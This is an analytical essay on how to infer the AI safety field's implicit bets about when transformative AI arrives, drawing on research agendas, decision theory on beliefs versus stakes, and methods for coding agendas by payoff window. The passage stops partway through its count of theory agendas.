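# How to infer which AI arrival dates the AI safety field is betting on from its research, staffing and training

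## What it means for a research field to bet on an arrival date

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophes, including human extinction. People in the field have long disagreed about when AI powerful enough to do that will arrive. They also disagree about which arrival date their own work suits, though that should be easier to settle.

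Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, thinks that people already working on the AI transition put extra effort into the possibility that AI comes soon, when the world is least prepared (*Broad Timelines*, Forethought, 2026). He approves of this as insurance, but suspects that some of them have gone further and are "actively betting on it coming early". He isn't sure, because "it is hard to know the full portfolio of work".

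The year before, Michael Dickens had reached nearly the opposite view in a review of the field's strategic gaps that the think tank Rethink Priorities commissioned. The executive summary, which Rethink Priorities prepared and Dickens edited, gives his claim that much current safety work is most useful if AI is more than 15 years away. In the body of the review, he goes further and writes that the large majority of today's efforts work best if AI is at least two decades away. When Ord's *Broad Timelines* appeared, Dickens commented on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy that he did not think people were hedging well against early arrival at all.

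Ord and Dickens both judged the field without counting anything. Ord sees many more calls for work aimed at very early arrival than for work aimed at late arrival, but those calls don't show how much work is being done. Dickens had three months and set technical research aside near the start to concentrate on political advocacy and animal welfare, so his verdict on the field as a whole is also an impression.

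### The field, the event and the date

The AI safety field is small. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates its size at about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person working full time. About 600 of these were in technical research and 500 in other work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The estimate relies on guesses about what share of each organisation's staff worked on safety, and one reader thought the total was probably much too low.

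Half of the field does technical research. It works on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), on monitoring and containing systems that may not be aligned, and on understanding how AI systems work internally. The other half does policy research and advocacy, and recruits and trains new people. Many technical experiments need a checkpoint, a saved version of a trained model that a researcher can load, question, alter and test again. Such experiments test the AI of a particular moment, so their results may not hold for the AI of 2040.

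The event they are all preparing for has several names, including transformative AI, which means AI capable enough to change civilisation. Ord offers some markers: the AI could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He chose this threshold because most plans have to produce results before AI reaches it. In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, published in August 2026, he called it "the deadline for alignment" (Wiblin 2026).

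One reader objected that these markers differ widely and that people could argue for years over whether AI had met any of them. Ord replied that a precise milestone only moves the difficulty. Forecasters who predict when AI could do 99% of today's fully remote jobs get stuck on how hard the last 1% is, and they still have to work out how that year relates to the deadline they care about. His reply is persuasive for someone planning a career, but it leaves a problem for anyone comparing dates, because years from different sources may refer to different events. Other writers forecast the full automation of AI research, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Dickens defines as AI able to match the economic output of at least half of humanity.

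The arrival date is the year in which transformative AI appears. Nobody knows it, so careful forecasters give a timeline distribution, which assigns probabilities to different arrival dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027* and one of the best-known advocates of early dates, has published his. Ord reports that Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2028, but that he gives only a 27% chance of it arriving by then. His median is 2030, and he puts 10% on dates after about 2050. Split by US presidential terms, he gives 28% to the current one, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to everything later. Ord's own distribution has a similar shape but is wider, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from three to a hundred years away.

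With distributions this wide, two people can sound like they disagree even though they hold the same view. One says that the world could change completely within a few years, and the other says that ten or twenty years is more likely than two or three. Ord points out that both statements are true under his distribution.

### Leverage

To decide what to work on, a person needs to know how likely AI is to arrive in a given period and how much good a unit of effort does if it arrives then. The second quantity is called leverage. People often argue that leverage is highest for early dates, because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then and because the risk of an AI takeover is greater.

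*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a Forethought research note by William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, sets out what the argument for betting on an early date misses. Later arrival gives the field time to grow and to understand its problem better. The note also compares how good the future would be, provided AI does not take over, if companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. MacAskill and Taylor estimate that this future is worth 30 to 50% more with a 2035 date than with a 2027 date, mainly because sudden early progress makes it more likely that a few people end up with most of the power. If a researcher could lower the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case, then at the top of that range she would have to lower it by more than 1.5 points in the 2027 case for the early date to offer her more leverage.

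MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that experienced researchers who can start immediately meet that bar. Funders probably don't, since large sums take years to spend well. People trying to improve the future beyond avoiding takeover probably have the most leverage if AI is more than ten years away. MacAskill and Taylor call the note rough, and its percentages deserve little trust. The structure of the argument is more reliable, and it implies that two people with the same timeline distribution can sensibly aim at different dates because they have different skills or work on different problems.

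The difference between a hedge and a bet also depends on leverage. Hedging means putting effort into a less likely period to limit the loss if AI arrives then. Ord describes it as giving early dates somewhat more attention than their probability alone would warrant. A timeline bet is an allocation of effort that does much better if AI arrives in one period than in another. Ord does not say how much extra attention turns a hedge into a bet, and nobody could say without first deciding how much leverage the early years have.

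### Three meanings of "betting on 2027"

Someone who says that the field is betting on 2027 may mean that its members expect AI to arrive that year. The claim may instead mean that members think their effort matters most if AI arrives then, whether or not they expect it to. It may also mean that their work would be useless if the date is wrong.

Three hypothetical colleagues work on AI safety at the end of 2026. The theorist gives transformative AI a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, but she works on mathematics that needs fifteen years because she thinks nobody can change the outcome if AI comes that soon. The experimenter gives arrival by that date only a 10% chance, but he estimates that a month of his work would do twelve times as much good in that case as in any other. Because twelve times 10% is more than one times 90%, he tests monitoring methods on this year's checkpoints.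 He expects the methods and his skill to be useful in 2035 as well. The planner also gives arrival by the end of 2027 a 10% chance, but she doesn't think her work would do more good in that case. She took a contract to write an emergency protocol for one company, built around its present managers and models, which would be useless if AI arrived in 2035.

The experimenter and the planner have placed a timeline bet on 2027. The theorist has bet against it, even though she is the only one of the three who would say 2027 with conviction if asked for a date.

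In practice, too, people can favor work on early arrival without thinking early arrival more likely than not. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argued in the first comment on Ord's essay that most people should focus on early arrival. He put the probability of full automation of AI research at perhaps 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. Much of his case is that work aimed at the near future has more effect, because it is easier to target when less will have changed, the early scenarios are more dangerous, and people think more concretely about what is close. He also expects such work to transfer fairly well if AI comes later, and thinks work aimed at late dates would transfer less well if AI came early. A field that followed his advice would look heavily committed to early arrival while many of its members thought later arrival at least as likely, and on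 his account it would lose little if AI came later.

Work that bets on the wrong date can lose only part of its value. Ord gives the example of a book that needs about five years from first plan to real influence. He gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* adds that even a hopelessly incomplete line of research can serve as a prompt for the AI researchers of a few years from now, who could continue it. That argument depends on having AI researchers whom people can trust with the problem, and producing them is a large part of the field's purpose. Still, if the argument is even partly right, work that looks like a bet on AI arriving in 2045 would keep some of its value if AI arrived in 2028.

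This partly resolves the conflict between Ord and Dickens. People can worry about early arrival, and plead with others to prepare for it, while doing work that will take fifteen years to produce results. Dickens thinks that is roughly what has happened. He finds it confusing, given how many people say they expect AI soon, and attributes it partly to temperament, because the field attracts researchers, who ask what will add to knowledge before they ask what will be useful in time. But the two still contradict each other about which kind of work is in short supply. Ord believes that the field underrates work that needs five years or more, while Dickens wants less long-horizon research in the academic style.

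The dispute is also about the whole field, and no one person's choices can decide it. Ord told Wiblin that individuals need not hedge across every date. He thinks people who can achieve something now should keep doing it, and people with a rare chance to build an institution over a decade should do that, as long as somebody covers each plausible period. Every researcher could then bet everything on one timeline and the field would still be hedged. Ord thinks the mistake is to treat one date as certain and let everyone else make the same bet.

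### Why statements are not enough

Relying on surveys of stated forecasts has problems, even though asking people is the obvious way to find out what they are betting on. The example of the theorist in the shared office shows one problem, and there are also more ordinary ones.

The year in a headline may be left over from an earlier draft. An *AI 2027* co-author explained, also under Ord's essay, that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. By the time he had moved to 2028, the draft was nearly finished and changing it would have been a lot of work. The other co-authors had different medians but went along because 2027 seemed plausible enough. Published probabilities can also differ from what a forecaster believes, all things considered. Greenblatt notes that his differ slightly, because he shifts them towards what he would think if he ignored other experts, so that people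 don't end up deferring to one another in a circle.

People can adjust what they say for an audience more easily than how they spend their time, and the value of some kinds of work depends on when AI arrives. MacAskill and Taylor observe that outreach to school and college students is worth much less if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027 than if that takes until 2035 or 2045. The same is true of building a safety community in China, which will probably take a long time. Detailed plans that use only techniques ready today are worth most if AI comes early.

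An outsider can observe five signals of the date a field is betting on: research agendas, published plans, career advice, training and hiring. A research agenda is a named line of research with a stated aim and method, from which one can estimate when its results would be ready and when they would be obsolete. Some organisations publish plans that name a year. Career advisers have to tell students whether a five-year doctorate is still worth starting. Training organisers choose how long to train people and for what kind of job. Employers choose between staff who are useful in their first month and juniors who will be very good in six years. Spending is not included, because the question is what people do.

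Some testimony suggests that beliefs about arrival dates change what people do. *Enough about AI timelines* describes people giving up workable projects that might not have peaked until 2029, then spending months looking for something faster, which was usually worse. This is one observer's account, and it includes no figures. An outsider who saw only the faster project also wouldn't know why the researcher had chosen it, since researchers have always liked problems that give quick results.

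## What an allocation of effort can and cannot reveal about beliefs

The difficulty of telling why a researcher chose a faster project is one case of a general problem that decision theorists have studied for more than sixty years. They have found a limit to what anyone can learn about a person's beliefs from her actions. The limit is easiest to see by calculating how much effort a set of beliefs calls for, then trying to infer the beliefs from the effort.

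### From beliefs to effort

We can divide the future into periods, such as early, middle and late arrival. Each period has a probability p that transformative AI arrives then, a leverage L, which is how much a given amount of progress matters if it does, and a tractability k, which is how much progress a given amount of effort produces on the problems that such an arrival would pose. People often use "leverage" to include tractability, but we keep them separate here to avoid counting a problem's ease twice. A period's weight is p × L × k.

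Each additional hour of work on a problem tends to do less good than the last, because the first people to work on it make the easy discoveries. If returns didn't diminish in this way, the best plan would be to spend every hour on the period with the largest weight. The faster they diminish, the more evenly a sensible person spreads her effort across periods.

A common assumption is that returns are logarithmic, meaning each doubling of effort adds the same progress. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) defends this assumption for problems of unknown difficulty. If a problem might as easily need ten years of work as a hundred or a thousand, going from ten years to twenty is about as likely to solve it as going from a hundred to two hundred. One more year of work therefore raises the chance of success in proportion to 1/x, where x is the total work people will have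 done on the problem by the time they need the answer.

Now take someone who divides her time between early and late arrival. An extra hour on either one is worth that period's weight divided by the hours it already has. If the extra hour is worth more on early arrival, she should move an hour there. Each move makes the next one less attractive, and she should stop when the last hour is worth the same in both places. At that point her hours are in the same ratio as the weights:

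share of effort ∝ p × L × k

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Someone whose weights for early, middle and late arrival are 6 to 3 to 1 should spend 60% of her time on early arrival, 30% on middle and 10% on late. In this formula, k must measure how much each doubling of effort achieves. If work in one area went twice as fast, the best split would not change, because under logarithmic returns the extra speed adds the same amount however people divide their hours.

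Returns may also diminish more slowly than this. A flexible alternative is to let progress grow as x^a, with a between 0 and 1. When a is 0.5, four times the effort buys twice the progress. The same reasoning about moving hours around then gives:

share of effort ∝ (p × L × k)^(1/(1−a))

If *a* is 0.5, the exponent is 2, so a period with twice the weight should get four times the effort. If *a* is 0.9, the exponent is 10, and the same period should get about a thousand times the effort. Logarithmic returns correspond to the limit as *a* falls to 0, where the exponent is 1.

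Evidence from other fields doesn't settle which value of a suits AI safety. In a post proposing a "law of logarithmic returns", Cotton-Barratt notes that US approvals of new drugs have grown roughly linearly while spending on them grew exponentially, as logarithmic returns would predict. But he also cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found logarithmic returns in mature fields and square-root returns, an a of 0.5, in young ones. Wagner-Döbler counted first-rate contributors, which may be a poor measure of progress. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, the funder Open Philanthropy has used a curve equivalent to an a of 0.625 for the charity evaluator GiveWell, and logarithmic returns by default for its own grantmaking. AI safety is surely a young field, with roughly 400 full-time equivalents in 2022, so 0.5 deserves at least as much attention as logarithmic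 returns.

### Working backwards

If a field spends 60% of its effort on early arrival, 30% on middle arrival and 10% on late arrival, then under logarithmic returns those shares are also the weights. Dividing each weight by the leverage and tractability of its period, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%, gives the probabilities.

If leverage and tractability are the same in every period, the implied probabilities equal the shares of effort, 60%, 30% and 10%. If early effort has three times the leverage, the early share is divided by three, and the resulting weights of 20, 30 and 10 rescale to probabilities of 33%, 50% and 17%. If early problems are also twice as tractable, the early weight halves to 10 and the implied probability of early arrival falls to 20%.

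For x^a returns, the first step is to raise each share to the power 1−a. The bottom half of the table gives the results when leverage and tractability are equal.

| Assumption | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic returns, equal leverage and tractability | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| The same, but early leverage three times as high | 33% | 50% | 17% |
| The same, and early problems also twice as tractable | 20% | 60% | 20% |
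| a = 0.5 | 47% | 33% | 19% |
| a = 0.625 | 44% | 34% | 22% |
| a = 0.9 | 36% | 34% | 30% |

All six rows are consistent with the same split of effort, so the split can't show whether the field's members think early arrival is more likely than not or give it a one-in-five chance. As *a* approaches 1, the implied probabilities all approach one third, because small differences in weight can then explain large differences in effort. The split reveals only how the periods rank by weight, which matches their ranking by probability only if leverage and tractability are the same for every period.

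The gap between weight and belief can be large for real people too. Trevor Levin, writing in the newsletter Multiplier in 2026, starts from Ryan Greenblatt's rough probabilities for when the most important decisions about AI will be made: 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. After Levin adjusts for leverage, using multipliers that he says could be quite wrong, 44% of the weight falls before 2029 and 13% after 2036. If someone divided her effort by those weights, an outsider who ignored leverage would think she gave the years before 2029 about three times the probability she actually does.

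Cotton-Barratt had run the calculation in the same direction eleven years earlier. His colleagues' median estimate made AI within twenty years about a fifth as likely as AI in the five decades after that. In his first model, extra work on early arrival was still about three times as valuable as extra work on late arrival, mainly because late arrival would leave time for much more work. His second model assumed that work on a problem attracts more work later, and in it work on late arrival was 1.5 times as valuable as work on early arrival. Both models used the same probabilities, so a field could put more effort into either early or late arrival without anyone in it having changed their mind about when AI would come.

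The field's effort is also hard to interpret because nobody allocates it as a whole. The formulas describe one person dividing a budget, but most researchers choose one project and give it nearly all their time. Suppose 60% of researchers give early arrival a 40% chance and the middle and late periods 30% each. Another 30% favour middle arrival by the same margin, and the last 10% favour late arrival. If each researcher works on the period they think most likely, the field's effort splits 60/30/10, while its average belief is 36% for early arrival, 33% for middle and 31% for late. The split suggests strong confidence in early arrival, even though each researcher only slightly favours one period.

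### Why watching more choices does not help

Observing more of a person's choices doesn't narrow down what she believes, even if an outsider could see every choice she would ever make. *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (Karni and Schmeidler, 1980) explains why. Decision theorists call the ways the world might turn out "states of nature". A person with consistent preferences acts as if she gave each prize a score in each state and added up the scores. Each score is the probability of the state multiplied by the value of the prize in that state. Halving the probability and doubling the value leaves the score unchanged, so all her choices stay the same.

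The standard theory, which Leonard Savage published in 1954, avoids this problem by assuming that a prize is worth the same whatever happens. Karni and Schmeidler considered cases where this assumption is plainly false, such as insurance on life, health or heirlooms. The economist Kenneth Arrow had claimed in 1974 that nobody could separate tastes from beliefs by observation in such cases. Karni and Schmeidler answered that this depends on which kinds of behaviour one is allowed to observe.

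In *Belief identification by proxy*, Tsakas (2025) describes a paralysed man who may recover within a year. His wife can buy insurance for $10,000 that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed, and she is indifferent between buying it and not buying it. If she bought it, she would lose $10,000 if he recovered and gain $90,000 if he didn't. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovering. But Tsakas supposes that she loves her husband and would value extra money more if he were well. If she would value it three times as much, the same indifference implies, by his formula, that she thinks he has a 75% chance of recovering.

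Arrival dates have the same structure. The periods are the states, and leverage times tractability takes the place of the value of money. A person's effort reveals the weight they give each period, which is the product of its probability and its stakes. Tsakas notes that anyone who only wants to predict the wife's next insurance decision can assume equal stakes and still get it right. Similarly, someone who wants to know where the field will send its next fifty researchers can use the weights and ignore beliefs. But treating the weights as a forecast of arrival dates is a mistake, because they reflect stakes as well as probability.

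In the extreme case, a person has nothing at stake if her belief is true, so her choices do not reveal it. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, imagines an expert on a foreign election who believes that a certain candidate will win, but detests him so much that no payment would matter to her if he won. Others therefore cannot use her bets to predict the result, even though she knows the country better than they do. Similarly, the theorist who expects AI by the end of 2027, but thinks it would then be too late to help, has no reason to plan her work around that date, so her work does not reveal that she expects it.

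*Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) makes a similar argument about ordinary economic data. In the ultimatum game, one player offers to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Players often offer half, which experimenters had taken as evidence of a taste for fairness. Manski worked out what six kinds of player would offer. Three care only about their own money and three care equally about both players' payoffs, and within each group the players differ in how likely they think a refusal is. Four of the six offer exactly half, including two of the selfish ones, who expect the other player to refuse offers well below half.

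Economists had usually inferred people's preferences from their choices by assuming that their expectations are correct. Manski finds this assumption implausible, because ordinary people trying to learn the odds face the same difficulties as economists. It can also produce serious mistakes. If teenagers ignore their own ability when they estimate what a degree would earn them, a researcher who assumes they consider it may conclude that they don't care about earnings at all. An outsider could make the same mistake about AI safety by assuming that everyone in the field shares a prediction site's forecast, and then reading any surprising project as evidence of odd priorities.

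Manski's remedy is to ask people for their probabilities and combine the answers with what they do. If a researcher states p and her effort reveals p × L × k, then dividing that product by p gives L × k, the combined leverage and tractability she must be assuming. This works only if she acts on the probability she states, and stated forecasts in this field have their own defects. Still, a reader could judge whether the implied leverage is believable by comparing it with published estimates, though these disagree.

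Decision theorists have looked for methods that don't need stated probabilities. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, add the preferences a person would have if the states had some hypothetical probabilities, and require these to be consistent with her actual preferences. Karni and Schmeidler's earlier paper illustrates the idea with a football fan who must choose between the stadium and the television without knowing whether it will rain. Before he hears the forecast, he can say that he will stay at home unless the chance of rain is below 10%. That answer shows how much he minds getting wet, whatever he believes about today's weather.

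One could ask a researcher the same question. Suppose she splits her time 60/30/10 but says she would split it 60/20/20 if all three periods were equally likely. Under logarithmic returns, her answer implies that she thinks early effort has three times the leverage and tractability of effort in either of the other periods. Her actual split then implies probabilities of 33%, 50% and 17%, as in the second row of the table.

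Later work shows that such methods are sensitive to their assumptions. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) found that the 1983 system depends on an arbitrary choice of hypothetical probabilities, so it does not guarantee a unique answer. It also found that the axioms Karni and Schmeidler first designed can be developed into a system that does. Baccelli argues that any complete solution has to use more than choices. The hypothetical split is an example, since the researcher reports it and an outsider cannot watch her carry it out.

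Another approach uses acts that change the odds of an outcome. Karni and Schmeidler mention a traveller who cancels a flight in bad weather and goes by land. Her choice makes an early death less likely and shows how much she minds one. Campaigning to delay AI similarly reveals a preference for later dates, and so something about the stakes. Many theorists came to think that the problem is solvable only where people can influence the outcome in this way, but Baccelli (2019) rejects this view in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*.

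Tsakas's solution is to have the person bet on something else. Suppose the paralysed man is in a drug trial and has a 50% chance of having received the drug. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she no longer cares whether he took it, so her bets about the drug reflect what she believes. Suppose they show that she thinks he is 80% likely to have had the drug if he recovers and 40% likely if he doesn't. Those figures average out to the known 50% only if she gives him a 25% chance of recovery. It follows that she gives him a 10% chance of recovering without the drug. The method is ingenious, but it requires a willing subject and a well-chosen side bet. Someone reading research agendas and job advertisements has neither, and has to rely on cruder tests that hold tractability or leverage fixed.

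### Payoff windows

Unlike the hours of work considered so far, a real project can help in more than one period. Each project has a payoff window, which runs from when its results are ready to when they are obsolete. The project helps only if AI arrives in that window. The planner's emergency protocol is ready within months and may be useless within two years. A newly trained researcher takes longer to become useful but can remain so for decades. A monitoring method tested on this year's checkpoints is ready soon, and how long it stays useful depends on how much later models resemble the current ones.

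Work that is ready early is therefore a bet against late arrival only if its results become obsolete before a late arrival, or if it displaces slower work that would have done more good. In a note for Forethought, MacAskill and Taylor observe that direct work aimed at early arrival builds a research community that can turn to other problems if AI takes longer, so the people may stay useful after their first results are obsolete. But they add that some work for late arrival suffers if it is postponed. A research field that needs ten years to mature will be five years behind if its founders spend the next five on something else.

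The probabilities that can be inferred from an allocation of effort depend on which arrival dates each kind of project is useful for. Suppose that the field splits its effort 60/30/10 between quick projects, which are useful whenever AI arrives, medium projects, which are useful only for a middle or late arrival, and slow projects, which are useful only for a late one. If returns are still logarithmic, leverage and tractability are equal, and the benefits of the three kinds of project add up, then the effort spent on each kind is proportional to the probability that it will be useful. That probability is 100% for quick projects. Medium projects get half as much effort, so the chance of a middle or late arrival is 50%. Slow projects get a sixth as much, so the chance of a late arrival is 17%. That leaves a 50% chance of early arrival, which is lower than quick projects' 60% share of effort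 because those projects are also useful if AI arrives later.

That calculation assumes that slow projects achieve no more than quick ones, but people seldom take on a ten-year project unless they expect it to achieve more. If the same effort achieves twice as much in a medium project as in a quick one, and three times as much in a slow one, the implied probabilities become 75%, 19% and 6%. A field that gives up larger results to finish sooner must be more worried about early arrival than its split of effort suggests. Inferring beliefs from a research agenda therefore requires knowing when its results will be ready, how long they will last, and what its researchers would otherwise be doing.

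The order in which people do things also matters. Cotton-Barratt points out that if AI comes soon, only the people working now can help, whereas many others will have the chance to prepare for a later arrival. Someone who thinks late arrival more likely can sensibly start with work aimed at early arrival and switch if AI has not come. Judged by her first few years, she would look far more convinced of early arrival than she is. But some preparation for late arrival belongs at the start. Ord argued in a 2014 paper that work on growth, self-improvement and choosing a direction is most valuable early on, since later efforts build on it. Recruiting and training students in 2026 may therefore suggest that someone takes late dates seriously.

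### What a single choice can show

A choice between two projects is sometimes more informative than a whole budget, because interpreting it requires no assumption about how quickly returns diminish. Suppose a researcher can do a fast project or a slow one, and she thinks the slow one would do three times as much good if it were finished before AI arrives. Each project's expected value is the good it would do multiplied by the chance that it is ready in time. If she chooses the fast project, she must think the slow one is less than a third as likely to be ready in time.

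If a researcher turns down a six-year project for a fast one that is a third as valuable but almost certain to be finished in time, she thinks there is less than a 33% chance that AI will take longer than six years to arrive. Had she accepted the slow project, her estimate would have to be above 33%. If she would accept it only when it was five times as valuable as the fast one, her estimate is between 20% and 33%. A few decisions like this would narrow her estimate to a fairly small range, provided that timing was the only reason for them.

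Leverage and obsolescence change the limits here as well. If the fast project's results matter three times as much when AI arrives within the six years, she could refuse the slow one while giving up to a 60% chance to a later arrival. If leverage is equal but the fast project becomes obsolete just as the slow one is ready, her refusal means that she gives a later arrival less than a 25% chance. An outsider also has to know what she turned down and how much better she thought it was, which people rarely publish. *Enough about AI timelines* describes researchers who gave up workable projects for faster and usually worse ones. This is the right sort of case, but an outsider can't calculate a limit from it without an estimate of how much worse the replacements were.

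Ord, for example, writes in his essay for Forethought that he used to think there was no time for another five-year book. But on his forecast such a book keeps 80% of its value, so it is a better choice than a quick project that is sure to be in time, as long as the book's full value is more than 1.25 times the quick project's.

For Daniel Kokotajlo, whose median is 2030, the same book would keep a little under half its value, so it would have to be worth more than twice as much as the quick project to be the better choice. The two men's forecasts are for somewhat different events, but they would lead to different decisions only if the book were worth between 1.25 times and somewhat over twice as much as the quick project. If it were worth five times as much, both men should write it. Because that range is narrow, most choices are weak evidence of a person's forecast. Ord thinks that a person's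 best option is often several times better than the next. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for the arrival date, so even people who expect AI fairly soon should be doing some slow work.

Levin's example in Multiplier is a two-year master's degree in public policy that would make someone 40% more effective in each later year. With a single arrival date at the end of 2033, enrolling makes no difference, because seven years of ordinary work equal five years of work that is 40% better. The degree is slightly better than not enrolling when Levin uses a distribution of arrival dates, and more clearly better when he considers the years in which the important decisions are likely to fall. It is worse only when he assumes that the years before 2029 have extra leverage. Someone who turned down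 the degree for that reason could still believe that 85% of the important decisions will come in 2029 or later.

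## Counting research agendas by when they could pay off

Researchers rarely publish the projects they turned down, but an outsider can sort their published work by when it could pay off and see how much effort goes into each period. The result depends heavily on what the outsider counts. In one catalogue of the field, tests of current models outnumber theory by as little as 1.3 to 1 or as much as 50 to 1, depending on the unit.

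### Whom and what to count

Counting starts with deciding who belongs to the field, and that decision can make the total several times larger or smaller. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics in the proceedings of twelve conferences. They counted work on making any model more robust as safety. *Whose Safety?* (Silva 2026, with Serena Oduro) limited safety to work on highly capable systems and to dangers such as misuse, misalignment and loss of control. Among the papers that both studies had collected, Roytburg and Miller had classified 1,882 as safety, but only 27% of these met the narrower definition. Nearly a third were classified as work on the reliability of ordinary models and another third as general machine learning.

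A narrow definition suits the study of timeline bets, because only people preparing for transformative AI can bet on when it arrives. Someone who makes medical imaging software more robust has no reason to think about arrival dates. But some cases are still hard to classify. AI companies employ post-training teams, which adjust a model's behaviour after its main training, and much of their work is a form of alignment. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a catalogue of about 70 research agendas by the consultancy Arb Research, puts these teams at more than 500 FTEs "in some sense". Including them would dominate the count. Companies need well-behaved products no matter when transformative AI arrives, so it is safer to leave these teams out and say what difference they would make.

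The next choice is the unit. The formulas that connect beliefs with allocations are about effort, so the natural unit is the FTE. It is also the hardest to measure, since few organisations publish how many people work on each agenda. Papers are easier to count, but a short forum post can count as much as an experiment that took a team a year. Agendas are the easiest to count, but their number depends on how finely someone divides the field. The people who compiled the review split and merged many agendas as they went along and expect to change the list again in later years. Counting in all three units is worthwhile because a pattern that appears in only one may be an artefact of that unit.

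### Three coding questions

The two coders then answer three questions about each agenda or paper. They should list the possible answers beforehand and work from the same text, such as a paper's abstract or the proponents' explanation of how an agenda would help.

Work needs current checkpoints if its main experiments require a trained model of the kind that exists today. A proof about idealised agents doesn't need them, even if its author illustrates it with a language model.

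Coders should estimate when someone could apply each agenda's results, assuming the agenda succeeds. They can choose among a few periods, such as within two years, two to five years, and more than five. Without the assumption of success, a coder who is sceptical of theory will put all of it in the last period, and the count will reflect her scepticism instead of when the research could pay off.

Some safety results may no longer apply if AI systems change architecture, meaning their basic design. Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, a type of neural network, and many safety tools work by reading or altering a network's internal activity. Researchers on one agenda in the review, called high-actuation spaces, expect such tools to fail if later AI runs on something different, such as hardware modelled on the brain. They are looking for a way to infer an AI's goals regardless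 of what it runs on.

The payoff window starts when results become usable, and the other two answers help to estimate when it ends. The table shows how one coder might answer the questions for six of the review's agendas.

| Agenda | Needs current checkpoints? | Usable | Survives a new architecture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy evaluations: how long a task an AI can complete alone | Yes | Within two years | Yes |
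| Sparse coding: splitting a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret | Yes | Within two years | Doubtful |
| "Other corrigibility": obstacles to building AI that accepts correction | Some of it | Two to five years | Partly |
| Agent foundations: the mathematics of agents, goals and decisions | No | More than five years | Yes |
| High-actuation spaces: goals described independently of hardware | No | More than five years | Yes |
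| Brain-like AGI safety: how the brain produces social and moral instincts | No | More than five years | Useful mainly if AI becomes more brain-like |

Autonomy evaluations and sparse coding both need a checkpoint, but working on them implies different bets about when AI will arrive. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Researchers can repeat an autonomy evaluation on each new model, and because it measures only what the AI achieves, it can still work if the architecture changes. People working on these evaluations are therefore preparing for late arrival as well as early arrival. Sparse coding maps a network's internal activity, and the map may be worthless for a network built differently, so this work depends more on AI arriving while transformers still dominate.

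The payoff from a research agenda can also depend on a new architecture, as it does for brain-like AGI safety. The review says this agenda targets a "yet-to-be-invented" form of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. If transformative AI turns out to be a scaled-up language model, much of this research won't apply to it, whether it arrives in 2028 or 2040. Researchers who are betting on a different kind of AI can therefore seem to be betting on a date, particularly when most people expect the familiar kind to arrive sooner.

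### Checking the coders against each other

Some of these answers are debatable. Another person might say that sparse coding won't be usable within two years, since the review cites researchers who reported disappointing results on practical tasks and moved on to other work. Two people should therefore code everything independently, then compare answers and publish how often they agreed.

The raw percentage of agreement can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose that each of two coders says "yes, it needs current checkpoints" for 90 agendas out of 100. If they had answered at random in those proportions, they would still agree on 82 of them, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

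kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the coders actually agree on 91 agendas, kappa is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. On the usual scale, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement, 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial, and anything higher is almost perfect. Agreement of 91% is only moderate here because nearly all the agendas were easy cases.

If coders still disagree after checking for slips, calculating the total both ways is better than forcing a compromise. For example, if they agree that agendas with 30 of 200 FTEs pay off late but disagree about agendas with another 40, the late share is between 15% and 35%. Anyone inferring a belief from that share should use the whole range.

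*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) is a useful model for such a study, though its subject is standards of evidence. Before coding any papers, Navaie registered a plan to draw a random sample of at least 30 alignment papers from four areas, ask five yes-or-no questions about each, and have two people code them. He then tried the questions alone on ten papers. None of the ten cited an independent check of its central claim, but the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers that do runs from 0 to 28%. A sample of ten agendas would leave just as much uncertainty about the share that pay off late.

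### Theory and evaluations in 2025

Nobody has yet applied the three questions to the whole field. The nearest substitute is to compare the theory and evaluations agendas in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which covers the year to 30 November 2025. Work with a late payoff seems most likely to be in theory, and work that needs current checkpoints in evaluations. The review's compilers spent about two hours on each entry, then asked about 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best.

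The theory group has nine agendas with 65 papers in total. Agent foundations, natural abstractions and behaviour alignment theory have 10 papers each, other corrigibility has 9, high-actuation spaces has 7, the learning-theoretic agenda has 6, heuristic explanations has 5, and tiling agents and asymptotic guarantees have 4 each. The FTE column has no entry for agent foundations. Of the other eight agendas, six are listed at 1–10 FTEs, asymptotic guarantees at 5–10 and the learning-theoretic agenda at 3, for a total of 14 to 73.

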